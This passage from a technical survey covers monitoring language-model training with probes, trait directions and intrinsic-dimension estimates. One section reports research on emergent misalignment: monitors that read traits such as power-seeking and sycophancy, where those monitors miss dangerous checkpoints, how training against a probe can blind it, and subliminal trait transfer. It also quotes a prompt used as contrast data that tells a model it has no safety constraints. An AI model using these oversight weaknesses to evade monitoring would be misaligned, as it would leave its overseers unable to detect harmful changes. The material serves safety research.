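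He still recommends the raw values for comparisons within a layer, arguing that scale is fixed there. That assumption fails across training checkpoints. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, raw critical noise fell in the early, middle and late layers but the rescaled average did not, so the size of the states must have changed within layers. Tracking fragility across checkpoints therefore requires the rescaled values, which in this run barely changed after accuracy had levelled off.

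The best evidence that fragility is a useful measure comes from fine-tuning. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on fables and fairy tales, on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on Darwin's prose. Final probe accuracy was 74% or 75% in each case, but average critical noise was 5.63 after the repetitive statements, compared with 7.38 after the fables and 6.94 after Darwin. An addendum to the paper replaced the coarse set of noise levels with an exact calculation and corrected for scale. The repetitive statements still gave the lowest value, at 1.37 compared with 1.75 for the fables and 1.87 for Darwin. However, the correction cut the difference from the fables to about a third of its earlier size, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.91. Because that interval nearly includes zero, more fine-tuning runs are needed before anyone relies on the difference.

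The paper also leaves out three standard controls: holding out individual words, paraphrasing the test sentences and inserting misleading words. Reblitz-Richardson argues that testing on new constructions is stricter than all three. It is a strong test, but he applied it to the second dataset, and the accuracy curve that levels off at 95% comes from the first. On that first dataset, word counts alone give 86% accuracy.

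### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

Ravulapalli and Chadha used prompts that list several pairings, add distracting text and then ask for one of the pairs. They tested Pythia-1.4B at four checkpoints on 400 such prompts with six pairings each. They sorted the model's errors by whether a probe found the right answer and whether the model gave that answer a probability of at least one in six.

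| Step | Model errors | Probe right, model's probability low | Probe right, probability at least 1/6 | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 64 | 11 | 255 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 64 | 10 | 247 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 134 | 22 | 150 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 147 | 78 | 47 |

The group with a correct probe and a low probability grew from 64 to 147, even though the model made fewer errors. The other columns suggest that the group grew because the pairings became much easier to decode, not because the model increasingly ignored information it had. The probe was right on 75 of 330 errors at the first of these checkpoints and on 225 of 272 at the last. Among the errors where the probe was right, the share with a low probability fell from 85% to 65%. Had it stayed at 85%, the group would have reached 192. The model's answers therefore improved too, but more slowly than its hidden states.

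A separate test on new prompts supports this. The correct answer ranked second in 12 of the model's 232 errors at step 1,000 and in 43 of its 193 errors at step 143,000. The typical gap between the correct answer's score and the top score nearly halved. Neither experiment follows individual prompts through training, and the sorted errors come from probes at a different layer for each checkpoint, so the table cannot show whether a particular error later became a correct answer.

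For early warning, the timing matters more than the size of the gap. Ravulapalli and Chadha reimplemented the experiment and ran it on every public checkpoint of the same model. Probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%, but they detected no difference in when the two began to rise. The probe was already above chance at the first checkpoint, so its accuracy may have started rising earlier. In the smaller Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, probe accuracy did not reliably rise.

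The same project shows how a poor probe can hide what a network can do. At step 8,000, pushing the hidden state towards the correct answer fixed 239 of 298 errors, while pushing it towards the probe's answer fixed only 56. The two interventions are identical whenever the probe is right, so the difference comes from cases where it was wrong. By the final checkpoint, pushing towards the probe's answer fixed 174 of 271 errors.

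*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap between a probe and a model's report about its own hidden states. While the model processed one of nine numbered sentences in a prompt, the researchers altered its hidden states by adding a vector four times as long as a typical state. The prompt then asked which sentence had been altered. The researchers compared the model's answer with the output of a probe on the hidden state at the last token.

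After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe on OLMo 3 32B was right 98.3% of the time, while the model itself scored 11.1%, exactly chance. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe was near its ceiling long before the model could answer, and its accuracy curve did not indicate when that ability would develop.

Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself. Each probe was trained on 288 labelled trials, whereas the model got no examples. The probe also does fairly well without a trained network. It scored 37.2% before the model had any training, against 11.3% with shuffled labels, because even a network with random weights passes traces of such a large disturbance on to later tokens. The result also depends heavily on the settings. Rubin and colleagues chose the main setting after a wider search, adding the vector at the layer and strength at which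 the released model answers best. When they added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, that model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

### Building a direction for a trait

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers can improve both probe accuracy and the model's answers. In the public versions of OLMo-2 7B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probe accuracy on the pairing task rose from 78.7% in the base model to 95.3% after supervised fine-tuning, while the model's errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 prompts. Later stages of training changed both only slightly.

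For safety, it often matters more whether fine-tuning changes a model's general behaviour, such as its honesty or tendency to flatter. Labelling individual hidden states for such traits is hard, so researchers use prompts that bring out opposite behaviours. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, used this method to monitor, predict and reduce changes in character during fine-tuning.

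Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, applied a version of it to honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for the opposite. (A system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation.) For harmlessness, one asks for a safe and responsible assistant and another tells the model that it has no safety constraints. They combined each with the same 30 questions and recorded the hidden state at the last token before the model's answer. This gave 150 states on each side. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

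$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}$$

The direction comes from the model before fine-tuning and does not change afterwards. To choose a layer, they pushed hidden states along candidate directions and looked for a strong effect on the model's text that left it coherent. At each later checkpoint $k$, the model processes 115 neutral prompts without any of the special instructions. The reading is the movement of its average hidden state along the direction:

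$$\Delta s^{(k)} = \bar h^{(k)} \cdot d - \bar h^{(0)} \cdot d$$

Dividing by the length of $\bar h^{(0)}$ makes readings comparable across models. Suppose the average state has length 50 before fine-tuning and its component along the harmlessness direction falls from 6 to 2. The reading is then $-4$, or $-8\%$ of the original length.

A trait direction is in effect a frozen probe, so it can go out of date, and a model's hidden states can move along it for reasons that have little to do with the trait. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports on 24 copies of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned for 24 different traits. About half the length of each copy's shift in hidden states lay along an axis common to all the copies. Even after subtracting this shared component, traits with opposite effects on behaviour did not correspond to opposite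 directions. Movement away from the harmlessness direction is therefore weak evidence of harmful conduct until someone has measured how far harmless fine-tuning moves the model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares a student model with a control. The student was trained on data from a teacher model whose system prompt gave it a certain trait, while the control was trained on number sequences that the teacher produced under a neutral prompt. Over the first 1,000 steps, the student's hidden states shifted more and more in the teacher's trait direction. In the control runs, the similarity to that direction stayed at about 0.1, so the shift came from the teacher's trait and not from fine-tuning in general.

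### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. It is a natural test for internal monitoring because the training loss measures only how well the model imitates the insecure code.

Nghiem and colleagues tested their trait directions on four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on several datasets, including harmful medical advice and ordinary mathematics, and took readings every ten steps. At the same checkpoints, the models answered general questions and GPT-4o judged the answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the percentage of misaligned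 answers from the seven readings. They then tested it on three new datasets, which gave 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| A single direction for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of past movement | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
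| Total movement of the average state | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The trait directions have a large advantage over training loss, but training loss is a weak baseline here. Total movement is harder to beat, since it requires no trait prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, total movement missed 24.0% of dangerous checkpoints, while the trait directions missed 1.8%. The choice of traits also mattered. Seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9%, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

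The low false-alarm rate depends on the prediction method. Using the same seven readings, gradient boosting, which also uses decision trees, flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints. A linear method flagged 21.1% of safe checkpoints and missed 16.6% of dangerous ones.

To distinguish harmful learning from general movement in the readings, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on safe answers to the same questions. The dangerous answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, while the safe ones produced at most 0.46%. In the Llama model, safe training moved the readings 72% as far as dangerous training, but the monitor predicted 21% as much misalignment. Across all four models, it missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. This is good evidence that the pattern across the seven readings carries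 information beyond how far they moved.

However, the monitor gives almost no advance notice. In 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead was zero steps. In practice, it is useful for identifying, with little compute, which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

The monitor also needs training examples of the kind of behavior it is supposed to detect. When the researchers removed all harmful-advice datasets from its training data, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the one other dataset that had made all four models misbehave, it missed 68.0%. The random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and retraining it on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The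 monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and retraining did not make it reliable on them.

A separate line of research looks for a sudden turn in the model's parameters. Turner and colleagues reported one in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which reproduced the effect with a very small LoRA adapter whose update is the product of just two vectors. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the test on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They measured the turn in an adapter vector $v$ at step $t$ as

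$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

This measure is $-1$ when the vector moves in a straight line and $+1$ when it reverses. In the first phase it spiked around step 200, but misalignment did not change then. In later phases it rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm also did not mark the transition.

Rao and colleagues studied mainly one model and one dataset, so they have not ruled out a sharp transition elsewhere. Their result is compatible with the trait readings, because those measure how far hidden states have moved, while $c_t$ measures whether the adapter's path bends. They also found that differences in answer length could mislead any such comparison. A few dozen safe examples at first seemed to cure the misalignment permanently, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers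 evened out the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

### Changes that nobody thought to look for

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares two models' average hidden states without defining any traits in advance. An automated agent uses the difference to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent did about equally well when the fine-tuned model was compared with the base model instead of the chat model, even though the difference then also included everything the model had learned in becoming a chat assistant. These tests compared finished models, and the task is probably easier after fine-tuning on narrow data than on a broad mixture.

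*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether early measurements can predict how a model's internal features will change during reinforcement learning. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The prediction used the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the average of a trait changes according to its covariance with reproductive success, but with reward in place of reproductive success. When a model was trained on school mathematics problems, features whose activity was initially positively correlated with reward tended to increase, and those with a negative correlation tended to decrease.

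Across three runs, predicted and observed changes from one step to the next had a correlation of 0.98. The experiment kept each feature's scoring fixed during training to isolate this selection effect, so it does not cover changes in the features themselves. A feature's initial correlation with reward predicted the direction of its change better than the size, because that correlation can change during training. Measuring it before a run could still show which features to watch.

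Probe readings are safer to use as measurements than as training targets. Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because it may stop detecting a property that is still present in the hidden states. This sometimes happened when Nikoulina and colleagues trained representations against a classifier.

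## How the intrinsic dimension of representations is estimated

Researchers can estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between hidden states alone.

Each point on a rolled-up sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, but its distances along and up the sheet are enough to locate it. The sheet's intrinsic dimension is therefore 2, however tightly it is rolled. The sheet is almost flat close to any single point, so a method that uses only short distances can find the dimension without unrolling the sheet.

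*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimension estimates between 5 and 38 for language models whose hidden states consist of 768 to 4,096 numbers.

### Two nearest neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, one of the most common estimators. For each hidden state, TwoNN uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the nearest and second-nearest other states. Their ratio, $m = r_2/r_1$, is at least 1.

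On a $d$-dimensional surface, the volume within distance $r$ of a point grows as $r^d$. Suppose that states fall independently of one another, with constant density out to the second neighbour. Exactly one other state, the nearest neighbour, then lies inside the ball of radius $r_2$, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The probability that it lies within $r_2/x$ of the centre is that smaller ball's share of the volume, $(1/x)^d$. In that case $m$ is at least $x$, so

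$$P(m \le x) = 1 - x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1.$$

The density does not appear in this formula, so it may vary from region to region as long as it is nearly constant within each small neighbourhood. Ratios tend to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions. Half of them exceed $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 on a two-dimensional sheet but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

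Differentiating gives the probability density $d\,x^{-d-1}$. For $N$ states, the log-likelihood is $N\log d - (d+1)\sum_i \log m_i$, and it is highest at

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log m_i}.$$

Aljaafari and colleagues use this version in TRACE and average the result over all layers.

Suppose five states have the ratios 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.08 and 1.40. Their logarithms add up to 0.740, so the estimate is $5/0.740 = 6.8$. Now suppose the first state has a near-duplicate in the dataset. Its $r_1$ becomes tiny, and its ratio might rise from 1.05 to 20. The sum of the logarithms then rises to 3.69, and the estimate falls to 1.4.

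Facco and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by fitting a line. According to the formula, plotting $-\log(1 - P(m \le x))$ against $\log x$ gives a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. They sort the observed ratios and fit the line to all but the largest 10%. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the fit gave 6.05 with all ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. On a rolled sheet, it gave 2.01 either way. Published TwoNN values may come from either version, and the two can differ considerably on data with near-duplicates.

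Random error is usually small. If the ratios were independent, the standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate would be about $d/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.2 for a dimension of 20 estimated from 10,000 states. Violations of the assumptions can cause much larger errors.

### Linear measures

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the states vary, in order of variance. The variance along direction $i$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the states' covariance matrix. One measure of linear dimension is the number of directions needed to cover a chosen share of the total variance, such as 90%. Two others require no threshold:

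$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, both formulas give $D$. With uneven eigenvalues, the three measures can differ greatly. Suppose one direction has variance 100 and each of 100 others has variance 1. Covering 90% of the variance then takes 81 directions, while the effective rank is 20 and the participation ratio is 4.0.

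All three measure how many straight directions the states occupy, so bending raises them. Take the closed curve with the 20 coordinates

$$(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 10t, \sin 10t).$$

A single number, $t$, fixes the position of a point on a closed curve in 20-dimensional space. If the 20 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance when $t$ is spread evenly over a full turn, the participation ratio and the effective rank are both 20. With enough randomly placed points, TwoNN would give about 1.

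A simple curve can correctly have a high linear dimension. Linear probes also work with straight directions, and *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites research that relates linear dimension to how easily a linear classifier can separate classes.

Linear measures also depend on sample size. Chun and colleagues show that, for roughly uniform data, the usual estimate of the participation ratio from $P$ inputs and $Q$ sampled coordinates follows

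$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true value}}.$$

In a language model all coordinates are available, so the bias should depend only on the number of inputs. A true dimension of 200 would then be estimated as 143 from 500 inputs and as 192 from 5,000. Much of this bias comes from terms that pair an input with itself, and Chun and colleagues correct for it by averaging only over terms with different inputs and coordinates.

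### Other quantities with the same name

In 2018 Li and colleagues used "intrinsic dimension" for a property of training rather than of hidden states. They restricted the parameters to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $P$ a fixed random matrix and $z$ a short list of numbers. Training changes only $z$. The intrinsic dimension in this sense is the smallest length of $z$ with which the network reaches a set fraction of its normal performance. Finding it means training the network repeatedly with different lengths.

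Aghajanyan and colleagues applied the idea to fine-tuning in 2021. They found that larger language models tend to have a smaller intrinsic dimension of this kind, according to the summary in *Less is More* (2025). That result is about how few directions the parameters need to move in to learn a new task. It does not imply that the hidden states of larger models lie on lower-dimensional surfaces.

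The dimension of gradients is separate from the dimension of representations. A gradient has one entry per parameter, and researchers can collect gradients from many batches or steps and count the directions they occupy, for example with the participation ratio. A low count means that the updates lie along a few directions in parameter space. Related research measures the dimension of the path the parameters follow during training. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) distinguishes this from the dimension of representations and notes that measuring it often takes substantial computing resources, because it requires all the parameters at many checkpoints.

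The same formula can measure different things depending on what it is applied to. Aljaafari and colleagues compute an effective rank from the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so their value describes curvature rather than hidden states.

### Sample size, noise and scale

TwoNN assumes that a state's two nearest neighbours are close enough for the density around it to be constant, which is rarely true in high dimensions. If 10,000 states are spread uniformly through a $d$-dimensional ball, a smaller ball at the centre needs $10{,}000^{-1/d}$ times the full radius to contain one state on average. This is 1% of the radius for $d = 2$ but 83% for $d = 50$, so even the nearest neighbour is far away in 50 dimensions. Collecting more data hardly helps, because halving the typical distance would take $2^{50}$ times as many states, or about a million billion.

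The resulting bias usually lowers the estimate. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026), TwoNN and a related estimator fell further below the true dimension as it increased. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) also reports underestimates on synthetic data. However, Facco and colleagues found overestimates on cubes and Gaussian clouds, which they attributed to the edges of the data. No fixed correction factor will therefore work for every dataset.

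Noise raises the estimate. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*, a 2026 paper, tested TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space, with a little noise in every direction. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high. For a circle, which has dimension 1, the estimate was 18.7. A rough calculation explains why. If the circle has radius 1, 500 points lie on average about 0.013 apart along it, while the noise had a scale of 0.05 in each of the 32 directions, so the distances between neighbours reflected mostly noise. The researchers drew no conclusions from the dimensions they measured in their own networks.

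More data can increase the effect of noise. Facco and colleagues sampled 50,000 points from a flat plane and added very small noise in 20 directions. With subsamples of about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. With larger subsamples, neighbouring points were closer together until noise dominated the distances between them, and the estimate rose. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range in which it stays constant.

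Another way to change the scale is to use more distant neighbours. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, developed Gride for this purpose. It usually compares the distances from a point to its $k/2$-th and $k$-th nearest neighbours, so TwoNN is the case $k = 2$. Gride is less sensitive to noise at larger $k$, but the density must then be constant over a wider neighbourhood.

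States must also be sampled independently. When Mordacq and colleagues placed points at equal intervals along a helix, TwoNN diverged instead of giving 1, because each point's two nearest neighbours were equally far away, making $m = 1$ and $\log m = 0$. Mordacq and colleagues propose an estimator based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of lines connecting all the points. For $n$ random points on a $d$-dimensional surface, the tree's total length grows as $n^{(d-1)/d}$, so its growth rate gives the dimension. This method correctly gave 1 for the helix.

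### Which hidden states to use

Researchers differ in which tokens' hidden states they use. Schulte and Rügamer use only the last token of each text, whose state can depend on all the tokens before it. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, average the states of all tokens in a sequence. For transformers trained on protein sequences, they estimated dimensions of about 20 to 32 at an early peak and 5 to 7 in the middle layers. Both methods give one vector per sequence, so the estimate describes how whole sequences differ.

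*Less is More* uses the states of individual tokens instead. Its main experiments run 7,000 sequences through the model, remove duplicate vectors and sample 60,000 of the remaining vectors. Removing duplicates is essential in models that process text from left to right, because texts that start with the same words give identical states for those words. An exact duplicate has $r_1 = 0$, which makes the ratio infinite. Near-duplicates remain, so trimming the largest ratios is still useful.

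Repeated words cause a less obvious problem. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) examined it in eight language models. They took sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off at a noun, and varied the number of different final nouns from 1 to 10,000. They estimated the dimension of the last-token states with Gride.

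Suppose the passages end in 100 different nouns, with 100 passages for each. States for the same noun tend to cluster together. With $k = 64$, neighbours 32 and 64 usually belong to the same noun as the state itself, so the estimate describes how one word's state varies with context. With $k = 256$, neighbours 128 and 256 must belong to other nouns, and the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged. For $N$ passages and $n$ different nouns, the changeover begins when $k$ reaches the number of passages per noun, or

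$$n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

The changeover occurred at the predicted point in all eight models. Sets with fewer distinct nouns had a higher dimension below that point and a lower dimension above it.

This effect can reverse a comparison. In ordinary text, nouns had a much higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer, but that sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

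By the same reasoning, TwoNN mostly measures variation within single words whenever each final word occurs at least three times and its states cluster tightly. In early and middle layers, nearly all the neighbours Osman and colleagues checked shared the same word, but in the final layers of their main model, the share fell to between 20% and 40% for sets with many different nouns. In sets near the changeover, this looser clustering produced a sharp second peak in dimension, which they consider an artefact.

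As with probes, the texts must therefore stay the same at every checkpoint, and so must the token positions, sample size and $k$. The estimate could still jump, for the same reason as in those final layers, if training loosens or tightens the clusters formed by occurrences of the same word. Recording the share of neighbours with the same word would help detect this.

### Local and global estimates

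TwoNN uses local distances but normally combines them into one estimate for the whole dataset, which can be misleading if the dimension varies between regions. Suppose half the states lie on a two-dimensional surface and the other half lie on a 20-dimensional one, well apart from the first. The average of $\log m$ is $1/d$ on each surface, so over the whole set it is $(1/2 + 1/20)/2 = 0.275$. The estimate is therefore $1/0.275 \approx 3.6$, while the average of the two dimensions is 11.

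*Less is More* therefore estimates a separate dimension around each token by applying TwoNN within the token's 128 nearest neighbours, then averages the estimates over all tokens. In the last layer of RoBERTa, for dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel, the middle half of the local estimates ran from about 5.5 to 8. Using fewer neighbours widened the spread. Small amounts of added noise changed the average only slightly, but larger amounts raised it by more than 1.

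The average also depends on the number of sequences, tokens and neighbours. The researchers therefore look at changes from a run's starting value and advise against comparing values between architectures.

Some papers use "global dimension" in another sense. Chun and colleagues use it for linear measures such as the participation ratio, which describe how the entire set extends through space. The closed curve with 20 coordinates has a global dimension of 20 in their sense, while a single TwoNN estimate for the entire set would be close to 1.

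### Whether the estimates track a real dimension

In general tests, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the best of the methods that assume flat neighbourhoods. Estimators are harder to test on hidden states, because nobody knows the true dimension of those states. Schulte and Rügamer avoid this difficulty with a mathematical limit that any true dimension must obey.

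Almost all standard network layers are Lipschitz, meaning they stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor. Such a layer can flatten a surface but cannot turn it into a solid, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. Yet when Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers of all three models. A consistent bias cannot explain this, because it would not change how the layers rank by dimension. Schulte and Rügamer also show that the exact dimension of a language model's hidden states is zero, since finite sequences from a finite vocabulary can produce only separate points.

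They traced the rise to the distances between states in the early layers, where a state's nearer and farther neighbours moved away from it by similar amounts. This brought the ratios of those distances closer to 1. If a state's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2, for example, their ratio gives an estimated dimension of 5.5. Adding 5 to both distances makes them 6.0 and 6.2, which raises the estimate to 30.

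These findings mean that the estimates can't be read as the exact dimension of a surface. The findings matter less if the aim is to describe the states at a chosen scale, as Facco and colleagues intended. Their example is a molecule whose atoms could in principle move in very many directions, but most of those movements are tiny. A useful dimension counts only the directions with substantial movement. In this sense, a layer can raise the dimension by amplifying directions that were previously too weak to count. But such an estimate has a clear meaning only if it is stable over a range of scales.

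When monitoring training, neighbour distances may not add anything to linear measures. Schulte and Rügamer found that the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is used to compute effective rank, rose and fell across layers in nearly the same pattern as the Gride estimates. They suggest that both mainly reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions. Since they compared only layers of finished models, the two measures may still diverge between checkpoints. Recording effective rank alongside TwoNN during training would show whether they do.

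## What intrinsic dimension has shown during training

Intrinsic dimension falls as generalisation improves in several experiments on arithmetic and fine-tuning, but not in others. Much of the case for monitoring it comes from small networks that grok, whose hidden states lose dimensions when the networks start to generalise. In large language models, though, better processing often comes with a higher dimension.

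### Dimension during grokking

In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) trained 16 two-layer transformers on modular division with different amounts of weight decay and training data. During each run they applied TwoNN, the nearest-neighbour estimator, to the last layer's hidden states on validation examples. When a network grokked, the dimension dropped suddenly as validation accuracy rose. The lowest dimension in each run averaged 8.53 for the networks that grokked and 16.16 for those whose validation accuracy was still low after 40,000 steps.

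Part of that gap may come from the training settings. Strong weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, and in the same paper it directly lowered the dimension of image classifiers. But the settings cannot explain the drop within a single run, because they stay the same throughout.

In runs that grokked late, the dimension spiked as validation accuracy began to rise, then fell below its earlier level. One such network was trained on 15% of the data with a weight decay of 0.01. Someone watching only for a fall would have missed the start of generalisation in these runs.

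*Less is More* used the same weight decay in every run and varied only the amount of training data. The task was addition modulo 197. Given "155 o 88 =", for example, the network should answer 46. The researchers trained small transformers for 60,000 steps on between 10% and 50% of all pairs, with five seeds for each amount. They averaged local TwoNN estimates over tokens from the training examples, so the measurement needed no held-out data.

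Training accuracy quickly became almost perfect in all the runs, while the dimension rose over the first few thousand steps. Networks trained on more than 20% of the pairs later generalised, and their dimension fell markedly. Networks trained on 10% or 15% did not generalise within the 60,000 steps, and their dimension stayed mostly flat after its initial rise. Training loss and accuracy would not have distinguished these two outcomes.

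The paper describes the fall in intrinsic dimension as predicting grokking, but the fall began at the same time as the rise in validation accuracy. It therefore gives no early warning to anyone who has a validation set. It is useful in practice when held-out examples are scarce or unlabelled.

### Dimension during fine-tuning

*Less is More* also fine-tuned RoBERTa for five epochs on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel. On other conversations from the same collection, the average local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations of the token-level estimates. It changed by only 0.08 standard deviations on Reddit comments and 0.10 on Wikipedia, so measuring the dimension only on general text would have missed almost all of the effect.

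The next experiment trained a model on the same conversations to track what the user wants. Validation loss reached its minimum after 7,500 batches and then rose, which would normally be a reason to stop training. But the model's accuracy at identifying the user's complete goal kept improving, and the dimension kept falling, until both levelled off after about 25,000 batches. The dimension followed nearly the same curve on training, validation and test data, so the training data alone would have been enough to detect the plateau.

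A plateau of this kind is weaker evidence than a fall. This experiment used a linear learning rate schedule. Such schedules usually shrink the rate towards zero, which makes most measurements level off late in a run. A run with a constant learning rate would better test whether a stable dimension means the model has nothing more to learn.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained a BERT model for eight epochs to recognise seven emotions in dialogue. The average dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8. Validation loss also rose strongly after the first epoch, so the researchers interpret the rising dimension as a sign of overfitting.

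The F1 scores complicate that interpretation. An F1 score combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. When the emotions were weighted by frequency, the F1 score declined from the end of the second epoch. When every emotion counted equally, it rose for about three epochs and then held steady. So the model was getting better at rare emotions while the dimension rose.

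Validation loss rose in both experiments, but intrinsic dimension fell during dialogue tracking and rose during emotion recognition. Researchers therefore can't infer a change in validation loss from a change in dimension, even when the same team measures dimension in the same way.

### Lower dimension without better generalisation

Image classifiers are a clear counterexample to the rule. Brown and colleagues trained networks on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with varying amounts of weight decay and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. More of either lowered the dimension of the last layer and, up to a point, improved validation accuracy. Beyond that point, validation accuracy fell, while the dimension kept falling and training accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

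The early layers help explain the failure. In these networks the dimension peaked near the input, and excessive regularisation lowered that peak too, so the networks were probably extracting too few features to classify new images well. Validation accuracy was highest when the early peak was high and the last layer's dimension was low, which made the ratio of the two a better guide to accuracy than the last layer's dimension alone.

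Measurements of weight matrices show that compression can also happen without generalisation. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and tracked the effective rank of their weight matrices. Effective rank is a linear measure of the parameters, so it does not directly give the dimension of hidden states. Weight decay shrank the initial random weights to 2% of their size within 4,000 steps. This shrinkage alone reduced the effective rank of one matrix to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later grokked.

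After step 4,000, the rank of the same matrix fell by a further 60% on average in the 29 networks that grokked, but by only 15% to 23% in the seven that never did. The size of this later fall distinguished the two groups, but an alarm triggered by any fall would have gone off in every run.

Optimiser settings can also change the rank after learning is over. Mehendale and Chopra took networks of a simpler type that had reached 100% test accuracy at step 20,000 and continued training them to step 100,000. They varied a small constant in the AdamW optimiser that normally only prevents division by zero. The first layer's effective rank started at 115.1 and ended between 94.7 and 117.8, depending on the constant.

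They also tested whether low rank causes grokking. To cap a matrix at rank $r$, they wrote it as a product $AB$ with inner dimension $r$. Splitting a matrix this way changes how it trains even without a cap, so the control networks used the same product at full rank. With a cap of 32 on the matrix described above, the transformers grokked at about the same time as the controls (14,350 steps against 14,100). Tighter caps delayed grokking or prevented it in some runs. When the cap applied to the embedding matrix, which holds a learned vector for each input token, 15 of 20 networks failed to grok.

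Compression accompanied generalisation in these networks, but imposing compression from the start did not make them generalise. Training a model to have a lower intrinsic dimension would therefore not necessarily make it generalise sooner.

### When to take the reading

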